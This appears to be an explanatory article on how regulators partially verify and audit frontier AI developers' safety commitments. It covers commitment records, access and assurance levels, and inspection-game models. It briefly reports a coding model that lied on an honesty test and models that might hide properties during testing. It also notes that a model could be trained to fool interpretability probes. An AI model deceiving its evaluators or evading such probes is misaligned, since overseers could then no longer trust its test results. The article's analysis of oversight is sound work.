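# Partial verification and negotiated audits of AI developers' safety commitments

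## What developers have promised and why regulators cannot check all of it

In the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), partial verification means checking some of a developer's safety claims, records or periods of activity and drawing a limited conclusion about the rest. A negotiated audit is an outside examination whose terms of scope, access or publication the developer has agreed to. The companies that train the most capable models, usually called frontier models, have made many promises about how they will test those models, guard them and report accidents. Regulators use partial verification and negotiated audits because no public authority has the staff, access or time to find out whether the companies keep every promise.

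### Three kinds of safety commitment

A safety framework is a document a developer writes to state which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a given capability threshold. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that measures what frontier models can do. All twelve promised safeguards on deployment, and eight named conditions under which they would halt development.

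OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical case. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two thresholds: a model with "High" capability, meaning that it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. OpenAI was rewriting the document by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, the company also promised a safety review before any model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to outsiders (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

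Voluntary accords are commitments that several companies make to a government without the backing of a statute. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies signed the current American one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026 and agreed under it to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

The remaining commitments are legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 and in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Each company writes its own framework and can choose which document serves as that framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the statute and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In *AI companies are testing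 the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher criticises this split on behalf of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks such policies. A regulator therefore has to establish which promises the law covers before checking any of them.

### Verification, evaluation and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation, which public debate often conflates. Verification confirms whether a specific claim or commitment is true, while evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model, system or organisation. Suppose a developer states that, before release, it tested whether the final version of a model could help with biological weapons. Verification would establish whether the developer ran that test, on that version and before release. Evaluation would measure how much help the model gives. Neither answer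 determines the other, because a developer may keep its promise with a weak test or skip the test on a model that turns out to be harmless.

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified outside party. For frontier AI, it draws on information that the developer does not publish. How much confidence an audit supports depends on what the auditor checked directly and what they took on trust, and a stated assurance level can record that degree of confidence.

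Partial verification also leaves inspectors to infer what they did not check. An inspector who reads the test logs for three of a developer's twelve releases has verified only those three. What the inspector can conclude about the other nine depends on how the three were picked and who supplied the list of twelve.

Brundage and colleagues report that developers who open their non-public records to outside assessors already typically do so under negotiated, one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

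### Why a full audit is out of reach

The most obvious obstacle is the volume of work. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) broke published frameworks into separate commitments and traced 69 in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, 49 in an early version of Meta's and 33 in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's. Many such commitments apply anew to each model. If a developer released ten model versions in a year, and thirty commitments applied to each version at each of the three stages that OpenAI distinguishes (research, internal deployment and external deployment), there would be 900 items to check. The thirty commitments and ten versions are hypothetical, and the total excludes training runs that never lead to a product.

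Outsiders struggle even to establish which model versions a developer has released. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, more than doubling Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning benchmark. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that users had been working with an unannounced model for seven days. That may be right, but only Google's internal build records could confirm or refute it.

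Internal deployments are even harder to check, since a model that only employees use leaves no public evidence. California requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. But the company keeps the evidence behind the summary.

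Much of that evidence is confidential for good reasons. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Source code and training methods are trade secrets, and the details of a test for chemical or biological misuse could help someone trying to misuse the model. A regulator that collected all of this would itself become a target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from other industries, such as letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. That lowers the risk of a leak, but it also means fewer people examine the material.

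Most governments also struggle to recruit and keep people who understand frontier systems. The same paper uses this to argue for private auditors under public supervision. Its lead author works at AVERI, an institute set up to build such auditing, so the argument comes from an interested party, though the staffing problem is real. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This shows that public bodies can do the work on selected models, but not that they could do it on every version.

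Checking is also difficult because both the AI systems and the developers' commitments change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer adjusts the model or the software around it, or because people start using it differently. An auditor who began testing OpenAI against its Preparedness Framework in July 2026 would have found the company rewriting that framework in August. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers had replaced a framework file with changed text under the same web address or version label.

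More money would ease the shortage of auditors and let them check more items. It would do much less about the last difficulty: the developer holds nearly all the evidence, including test logs, records of who approved a release, and messages in which staff raised doubts. An outsider who finds no record of a failed test cannot tell whether the test succeeded, never happened, or left a record that someone withheld. Brundage and colleagues judge that an audit that could rule out serious deception by the company is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

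### The record of compliance

The limits on what regulators can check matter because developers cannot be relied on to keep their promises. The crudest check is whether they published the documents at all. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one, so at least eight of the twenty had not done so.

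*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful scoring of an earlier set of promises. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from fifteen AI companies, on subjects such as adversarial testing, protection of model weights and public reporting, and Apple signed in 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scored all sixteen companies on material they had published themselves by 31 December 2024. Two team members independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

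The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. The average for that commitment is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the body of the paper. The 22.9% figure cannot be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average can be at most 20.8%.

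Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The July group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than fifteen months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business practices fitted the commitments better. Their figures support this, and the date of signing probably explains little of the difference. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of the largest developers, and average 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average.

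The study measures how far an outsider could confirm compliance from public documents after more than a year. For nearly half the indicators, an outsider could not. A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, because apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish their evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. High scores also need careful interpretation. The commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images averaged 92.2%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and passed by default.

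Later research has tracked how developers revise their promises. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions, eight of which came with some published account of the revision from the developer. For 64% of material changes in those eight pairs, someone reading only the developer's account would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague pointer to the right commitment or type of commitment counts as enough. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document, although developers also added 173 new commitments. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research relative to 2020–2024, then dropped the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

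These percentages are less reliable than they look. The study has one author, who wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and the other coders were all language models made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied. The coders often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, but the finding that most changes weaken a commitment held across coders. Inspectors have good reason to keep the old versions, because anyone who audits against the current text alone accepts every unannounced weakening as the new baseline.

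A panel assembled by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety think tank, reached a similar view using a different method. Its July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The grades are the judgements of seven reviewers, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

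Compliance tends to break down in disputes over what a company promised, and in two such cases no independent body had the authority to settle the question before release. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, which OpenAI had not clearly met. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

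### What a regulator can do with a partial view

A regulator that cannot check everything chooses which developers, claims, records and dates to sample. If developers cannot predict the choice, they have reason to keep all their records in order. A clean result is much weaker evidence of compliance if they can predict the choice or supply the list from which the regulator chooses.

A regulator also controls when it escalates. It might first request a single document, and an incident, a contradiction or an unexplained change to a framework might then justify interviews or direct access to systems. Wang and colleagues could not escalate, so they had to give a score of zero when they found no public evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. A regulator can ask to see the programme.

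Cooperation has drawbacks for developers, which the regulator can partly offset by offering fewer inspections to those with a good record, firm protection for trade secrets, or a lighter penalty for a company that reports its own breach. Because the developer knows where the problems are, an honest disclosure may quickly reveal some that a search would miss. The risk is that a developer only appears to be open, and the regulator grants these benefits in return for information already on the company's website.

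Finally, the regulator can threaten fines, restrictions on a model, or exclusion from a market. A developer tempted to skip an expensive test has to weigh the savings against the chance of an inspection, the chance that the inspection finds the breach, and the severity of the sanction that would follow. Because these three factors multiply, strengthening one achieves little when another is close to zero, as when a regulator sets heavy fines but never inspects.

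## Turning a commitment into claims that can be checked

A safety commitment often makes several claims in one sentence, and each claim needs its own evidence. A regulator therefore starts by copying the exact wording, with its date and version, and splitting it into parts that could each be true or false on their own. For each part, the regulator then notes what evidence would show whether it is true, who holds that evidence, and what access an inspector would need.

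A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and makes 200 release decisions a year, counting updates as well as new models. It has promised to test every model for biological-weapons capability before release and to add safeguards whenever the result is above a set threshold. That promise contains or depends on at least eight claims.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds it | Access an inspector needs |
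|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer fixed the test, the threshold and the safeguards in writing beforehand | Document | Dated versions of the framework and test protocol | Developer, though some parts are public | Internal documents |
| The list of 200 release decisions is complete | Process | Deployment logs, compared with the list | Developer, and sometimes its cloud provider | Logs from the systems that serve users |
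| The test came before the release | Process | Time-stamped test results and release approvals | Developer | Internal records |
| The tested model is the one users received | Process | Matching fingerprints of the model files, and matching settings | Developer | Records from both the testing and the serving systems |
| No undisclosed training run produced another model | Physical fact | Records of computing power, compared with the chips available | Developer and cloud provider | Compute records, perhaps site visits |
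| Outsiders cannot copy the weights | Physical fact | Access logs and attempted break-ins by hired testers | Developer | Security systems and premises |
| A model that scored below the threshold lacks the capability | Behaviour | Independent tests with safeguards switched off | Anyone able to run the model | A version of the model that does not refuse |
| The safeguards block dangerous requests | Behaviour | Attempts to get past them | Anyone able to use the product | The model as users receive it |

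A fingerprint here is a short code that a program computes from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. The claims about when the test took place, which version it covered and whether a result is sound recur with every release. These claims alone give the regulator 600 items a year.

### Documents, processes, physical facts and behaviour

Claims about documents are the easiest to check, since an inspector only has to obtain the right version and read it. They are also easy to overrate, because a protocol that describes a demanding biological test doesn't prove that anyone ran the test.

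Process claims concern what people did and in what order. The usual evidence is a log or an approval record, which the developer's own staff create and could backdate. An inspector can look for a second record from a different team or system. For instance, running a test uses computing time, so internal billing records should show a job of roughly the right size on the date in the test log. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff in several departments and check whether their accounts of how releases happen match the written policy.

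An inspector checking that the released model matches the tested one needs to compare more than fingerprints of the weights, because the weights are only part of what users receive. A developer can change the risk without changing the weights by connecting a new tool, loosening a filter, or sending some users' requests to a different model.

Physical facts tend to leave traces outside the developer's paperwork, such as data centres' electricity use and cloud providers' invoices. Compute accounting systematically tracks computing power to confirm that a developer used it as described and to reveal large undisclosed training runs. It is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors in less demanding audits will have to take compute figures on trust. Weight security matters to the biological promise because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its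 safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

An inspector who can run the model can test claims about its behaviour directly instead of relying on the developer's evidence. These tests are better at showing that the model has a capability than that it lacks one. One clear success on a biological test proves that the model has the capability, but a hundred failures may only mean that the inspector prompted the model poorly or that a filter hid what it could do.

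### Three levels of access

How much those failures prove depends largely on what the evaluator could do with the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three access levels.

At AL1, the evaluator has black-box access and can send requests to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. The developer supplies minimal information. AL2 adds grey-box access, a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. The developer also supplies substantial information about training and safeguards. At AL3, the evaluator has white-box access and can examine all the model's internal calculations and retrain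 it for a test. The developer supplies comprehensive information.

The time evaluators get varies just as widely, from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with a week can run existing tests but has little time to design new ones or find out why a test failed.

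The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define what that means in practice. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues interpret as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when capability changes drastically or the release decision depends on the result.

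If most of the hypothetical developer's 200 releases are minor updates, this would let the inspector skip a deep examination of most of them. But the developer would decide which updates to call minor, so the inspector has to treat that label as another claim to check.

An evaluator sometimes needs the right version of the model more than deeper access. To find out whether a model has the biological capability, the evaluator needs a version with refusals and filters switched off, which a developer can provide through ordinary black-box access. Testing whether the safeguards work requires the configuration that users receive, with the safeguards switched on. An evaluator who tests only this second version and reports that the model "could not help" has confused two of the claims in the table. Deeper access also puts trade secrets at risk, so the two sides usually have to negotiate over it.

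### What each assurance level takes on trust

An access level describes only what the evaluator could examine. Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits, including their length and methods, on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the hypothetical developer.

| Level | Typical audit | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could report |
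|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks on one system, with black-box access | The company's statements, largely at face value | "In three weeks we found no sign that this model can help make a biological weapon." |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | That the areas sampled represent the rest, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | "We repeated some of the developer's biological tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule for those models." |
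| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | "We saw every major training run and release, and a biological test came before each release." |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification that allows for deliberate cheating | That the chips and cryptographic tools are sound, and that nobody has found a wholly new way to evade checks | "The records confirm this even if the developer tried to hide a model from us." |

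For the biological promise, much of the practical gain comes from moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor learns something about one model and almost nothing about the other 199 decisions. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the models being examined are the ones in use, and can catch a developer that reports only its favourable results. Neither auditor would reliably find a model the developer had left off its list, because both assume the developer is not hiding systems from them.

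Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit is 0.005% of the hypothetical developer's revenue. Even a separate AAL-1 audit of every release would cost $60 million to $120 million, or 0.3% to 0.6% of revenue. But qualified people would run out well before the developer's money did, because at three weeks each, those audits would take 600 team-weeks, or about twelve teams working all year for one company.

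The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It gives early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if significant investment begins soon. These dates are more aspirations than forecasts, because no developer has yet had an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. Some of the tools these audits require, such as tamper-evident records across a company's whole computing infrastructure, are still at the research stage.

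### Whether the rules call for more than verifiers can check

Some commitments contain claims that cannot be checked with current access, even when they are split into smaller ones. In their position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, published in May, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to find out how common this is by comparing 21 governance instruments with the access that independent verifiers have. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines that governments and international bodies have produced since 2019. The other four, included for comparison, are a 2019 OECD recommendation, a United Nations resolution, the developers' own frameworks, and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed.

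For each instrument, they recorded what it explicitly requires, what would have to be true of the model for that requirement to make sense, what evidence the instrument accepts, and what access that evidence assumes. They placed the access on a five-step scale: behavioural access, documents, grey-box access, white-box access, and access that only a state can compel. They then compared it with the highest level that four evaluation bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. A Green rating means that verifiers already have the access they need, Amber that special access arrangements could close the gap, and Red that such arrangements could not close it with tools now in wide use.

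No instrument was rated fully Green. Sixteen are Amber, one has no rating, and three are Red: California's SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047, and the EU AI Act's provisions for high-risk systems. Seth and Sankarapu report four Red ratings, apparently because they counted SB 1047 twice. Singapore's AI Verify, a set of software tests with a questionnaire, is the only one rated partly Green, because it covers only claims that a test can settle, such as whether a system stays within a stated level of bias.

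The individual ratings deserve little weight. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text and relied on summaries for the rest. Their colour ratings also do not follow from their own definition. Behavioural access is the lowest step on the scale, so an instrument that assumes nothing more should be Green, yet they rate eight such instruments Amber. They give SB 53 and the EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models the same access code, but rate SB 53 Red and the EU rules Amber.

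The colours seem to depend on a judgement about the claims behind each instrument. The paper treats SB 53 as calling for proof that a model has no hidden objectives, although by the paper's own account the statute requires a developer to describe its assessment of catastrophic risk. The sensitivity test changes five of the Amber ratings for simpler claims but keeps the assumption that each instrument also requires proof that some hidden property is absent.

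Their central argument is sound without the matrix. A model that conceals a property during testing produces the same record as one that never had it, so test results alone cannot establish that the property is absent. A regulator can instead replace a broad claim, such as "this model cannot help make a biological weapon," with a narrower one that an auditor could confirm or refute, such as "this model failed these tests, with safeguards off, after twenty days of attempts by specialists."

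The other response is to look inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu outline a trial in which a developer claims, for example, that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. The developer would back the claim with three kinds of internal evidence. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a request falls under the claim. The second is a test that alters parts of that activity to see which produce the refusal. The third is a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training. An outside verifier would reproduce all three on sealed hardware and publish the result either way.

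In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But they consider the probes and smaller-scale alterations practical today only for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the full procedure infeasible for models above about 400 billion. A developer could also train a model to produce the expected reading on a probe. For now, a regulator will have to rely on the narrower claim for the largest models.

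### When the developer chooses the evidence

Suppose the hypothetical developer skipped the biological test for 40 of its 200 releases. If an inspector picks one release at random and asks for the test log, there is a one in five chance that no log exists. If the developer picks the release, it will always produce a log, exactly as it would have done after testing all 200. The log may be perfectly genuine, but it does not help the inspector tell the two situations apart. (How much a larger random sample would reveal is a separate calculation.)

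Selection distorts test scores in the same way. If a model passes a test by scoring below a threshold, and does so in half of all runs, a developer that runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of being able to report a pass. A claim about a test result should therefore include how many times the developer ran the test and what happened to the other results.

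Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. This inference depends on the assumption that a compliant developer would have handed over the evidence. A missing log is therefore strong evidence against a developer that promised to keep logs, but a refusal to email a list of dangerous biological prompts is very weak evidence, since a careful developer would refuse as well.

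An inspector's inferences therefore depend on what each kind of developer can show. Green and Laffont (1986) model this in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. Each company has a type θ, which it knows and the regulator does not, and it can send only the messages in a set M(θ). If nobody can check the messages, every type can send every message. If every message can be fully checked, each type can send only the true one. Partially verifiable information covers the cases in between, where a company can pass for some other types but not all.

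Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restates the main example from earlier work, which has three types. Applied to AI testing, these can be called poor, adequate and thorough testers. A poor tester can present itself as poor or adequate, an adequate one as adequate or thorough, and a thorough one only as thorough. All three want clearance to release, but the regulator wants to clear only the adequate and thorough testers.

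If the regulator clears every company that claims to be adequate or better, the poor tester is cleared by claiming to be adequate. If it clears only companies that claim to be thorough, it makes the right decision every time, because the adequate tester can make that claim and the poor tester cannot. But the adequate tester then has to overstate its work to get the clearance it deserves. No rule in this model produces the same decisions while also getting every company to describe itself truthfully.

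This surprised economists because of the revelation principle, a standard result for cases where nobody can verify anything. Under this principle, if a regulator can achieve an outcome with some set of rules, it can also achieve it with rules that make honesty each company's best policy. Green and Laffont showed that with partial verification the principle holds only under certain conditions. The example breaks their nested range condition, which requires that if a poor tester can pass for adequate and an adequate one can pass for thorough, the poor tester can also pass for thorough.

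Strausz solves the problem by separating what a company says from what it has to show. A developer whose testing is adequate says so truthfully, and the rule then requires it to provide evidence that a poor tester could not produce, such as a report from an outside laboratory that only accepts tests above a certain standard. Regulators should specify, for every claim, required evidence that a non-compliant developer could not supply. A polished test summary would not qualify because any developer can write one.

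### When the inspector can check only one thing

An inspector may have time to verify only part of what a developer says. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out the best rule for a listener who can check only one of two facts and announces the rule in advance. The speaker knows both facts and always wants the listener to accept, while the listener wants to accept only when the facts justify it.

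For the hypothetical developer, let x be the quality of its biological testing and y the strength of its safeguards. Each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. A release is acceptable when x + y is at least 1, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in the other. The inspector can verify one score.

An inspector who ignores what the developer says can do no better than to check x and accept if it is at least 1/2. That decision is wrong with probability 1/4. The alternative is to let the developer choose which score to show, and to accept if that score is at least some threshold z. For thresholds of 1/2 or more, this rule produces two kinds of error:

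- The inspector wrongly accepts when one score is at least z but the two add up to less than 1. On a square with x and y as its sides, these cases form two triangles with legs of length 1 − z, so their total area is (1 − z)².
- The inspector wrongly refuses when both scores are below z but add up to at least 1. These cases form one triangle with legs of length 2z − 1 and an area of (2z − 1)²/2.

The probability of error is therefore (1 − z)² + (2z − 1)²/2. Its derivative is 6z − 4, which equals zero at z = 2/3. At that threshold the probability of error is 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6. Thresholds below 1/2 give a probability of error above 1/4.

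Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule improves on 1/6, even if the inspector chooses at random which score to check. Suppose one developer has scores of (0.6, 0.6) and deserves acceptance, while two others, at (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6), do not. Rejecting the deserving developer is an error. If the inspector instead accepts it after checking x, the developer at (0.6, 0.3) could have passed by saying the same thing, as could the developer at (0.3, 0.6) if the inspector checked y. The error probabilities for the three developers must therefore add up to at least 1.

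The rest of the proof fits such trios into the square without overlap. Acceptable developers with both scores at most 2/3 fill a triangle of area 1/18. Lowering either score by 1/3 makes any of them unacceptable, which gives two more triangles of the same size. Errors across these three triangles must total at least 1/18. The same bound holds for a second set of three triangles, which starts from acceptable developers with x above 2/3, y between 1/3 and 2/3, and a sum of at most 4/3. Lowering y by 1/3 or x by 2/3 makes these developers unacceptable. Swapping x and y gives a third set. The nine triangles do not overlap, so every rule errs with probability at least 3 × 1/18 = 1/6, as the paper claims.

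Letting the developer choose thus cuts errors by a third, because many unacceptable developers have no score as high as 2/3. A hand-picked test log, by contrast, was worthless because every developer with at least one genuine log can produce one.

A threshold of two-thirds is best only if both errors are equally bad, and it produces twice as many wrongful acceptances as wrongful refusals. For biological weapons, a regulator might consider a wrongful acceptance ten times worse than a wrongful refusal. The best threshold among rules of this form then rises to 11/12. Wrongful acceptances fall to 0.7% of all cases, but the inspector refuses about 69% of the developers that deserve acceptance. Paying for a second check seems better than refusing that many deserving developers.

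The model also assumes that the inspector measures the chosen score exactly and that a developer loses nothing by making a false claim. Real tests are noisy, which weakens the result, but a regulator that can punish false claims should be able to do better than 1/6.

For some claims a single check is useless. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a speaker who has to show that two quantities are equal, when each is equally likely to take any of three or more values. No rule based on checking only one quantity makes fewer errors than refusing everyone. The claim that the tested model is the one users received has this form, because the inspector has to compare a fingerprint from the testing system with one from the serving system. An inspector who can obtain only one fingerprint should mark the claim as unverified.

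## Deciding whom to inspect and how often

Suppose the hypothetical developer, with $20 billion in revenue and 200 release decisions a year, could gain $40 million by skipping the biological test on a major model and launching early. If the regulator catches the breach, it imposes a $600 million sanction, an illustrative figure because real penalties vary widely between laws. In this example, an inspection finds the breach half the time, though the rate depends largely on how many records the inspector samples.

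Let q be the inspection rate, d the detection probability, S the sanction and g the gain. A developer that cares only about expected money complies when

q × d × S ≥ g.

Here the inspection rate must be at least 40 / (0.5 × 600) = 13.3%, or two inspections for every fifteen such releases. The reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, in which offenders weigh the gain against the chance and severity of punishment.

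The required rate changes sharply with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| The sanction doubles to $1.2 billion | 6.7% |
| The developer pays three years later and discounts money by 10% a year | 18.3% |
| Inspections find one breach in ten | 66.7% |
| The gain is $400 million | 133%, which is impossible |

The case in the last row is a realistic worry. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $1.7 billion a month, so an early launch could easily be worth more than $40 million. If the gain exceeds d × S, here $300 million, even inspecting every release does not deter the breach, and the regulator needs better detection or a larger sanction.

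### Why a higher penalty can lead to fewer inspections

The deterrence condition treats the inspection rate as fixed, but a regulator that finds few breaches may decide to spend its money elsewhere. An inspection game models the choices of both the regulator and the developer. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million, and a breach causes $100 million of public harm unless an inspection catches it. The table gives the payoffs in millions of dollars, with the developer's payoff first.

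| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer breaches | −260, −51 | 40, −100 |
| Developer complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A developer that breaches and faces an inspection gains 40 and expects to lose 300 (0.5 × 600), for a net of −260. The regulator pays 1 for the inspection and still expects half the harm.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always complies, the regulator saves money by not inspecting. The developer then does better by breaching, which makes inspection worthwhile again. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. The developer is indifferent when the inspection rate q satisfies 40 − 300q = 0, so the regulator inspects 13.3% of releases. An inspection saves the regulator an expected 50 when there is a breach, so the regulator is indifferent when the breach rate x satisfies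 50x = 1, which means the developer breaches in 2% of cases.

If the sanction doubles, the developer becomes indifferent at an inspection rate of 6.7%, so inspections halve. The breach rate stays at 2%, because it depends only on the cost of an inspection, the chance of detection and the harm that detection prevents. Tsebelis applied this kind of game to police and offenders in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) and reached the same conclusion with two more elaborate models in *Penalty and Crime* (1993). In the model used here, better or cheaper inspections do reduce breaches. Raising the detection probability to 0.8 cuts the breach rate to 1.25%.

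The result depends on what the regulator wants and how freely it can adjust. If the regulator also counted the $600 million fine as income, the breach rate would be 0.29%, and doubling the fine would lower it to 0.15%. Pradiptyo (2007), in *A Refinement of the Inspection Game*, rebuilt the payoffs using empirical studies and concluded that harsher punishment may reduce offending, as long as the authority does not change its level of enforcement. This condition leaves much of Tsebelis's point intact, because his result comes from the authority changing its enforcement in response to the harsher punishment.

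Real regulators and developers may never settle at these exact percentages. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a similar game in which one AI model answers questions and another decides whether to check the answers. The equilibrium has the same structure, with the first model's error rate depending on the second model's rewards, but gradual learning generally does not lead to it. They therefore adjusted the rewards repeatedly during training, and report up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming tasks. For the regulation of companies, this suggests only that a legislature that raises fines should not assume inspections will continue at the old rate.

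### Committing to an inspection rate

A regulator can escape this equilibrium by fixing its inspection rate in advance. If it announces that it will inspect 14% of major releases, and the developer believes it, a breach would bring the developer an expected loss of $2 million, so it complies. The regulator then spends an average of $140,000 per release on inspections, compared with an expected cost of $2 million per release in the equilibrium without commitment. The inspection rate barely changes, but the breach rate falls from 2% to zero. A higher sanction also becomes useful, because it lets the regulator announce a lower rate without causing more breaches.

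This advantage is known as inspector leadership, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes as a natural fit for inspection problems. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) examines an inspector with a limited number of visits over many periods. An inspector that commits to a random schedule can use the same one as an inspector that does not, but with commitment the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. A developer that knows the regulator has three visits a year, and sees the third take place in September, can therefore breach without being inspected until January. The regulator can remove this safe period by deciding at random, separately for each release, whether to inspect, and by keeping money in reserve in case more inspections are drawn than expected.

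An inspection rate is harder to maintain than to announce. Once the developer complies, inspections find no violations, and a finance ministry can reasonably ask why it is paying for them. Inspectors would also rather work on cases where they suspect a violation. A commitment to the rate is therefore more credible if a statute sets a minimum, the money cannot be moved to other work, and a separate body runs the random draw that selects inspections.

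### Checking the claims that bring relief

Some reports need much less checking than others. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor who cannot see a borrower's income but can pay to verify it. Under the efficient contract, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the investor verifies only when the borrower reports too little income to pay it. All unverified reports must lead to the same payment, because otherwise the borrower would always give the one with the lowest payment.

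Reporting that a model scored below the threshold on the biological test is like reporting a low income, because it spares the developer the cost of safeguards. A developer has little reason to invent a score above the threshold, since it would then take on that cost. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on low scores. Townsend's basic model requires verifying every such report, which would be expensive if most releases score below the threshold. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, showed that random checks can do better.

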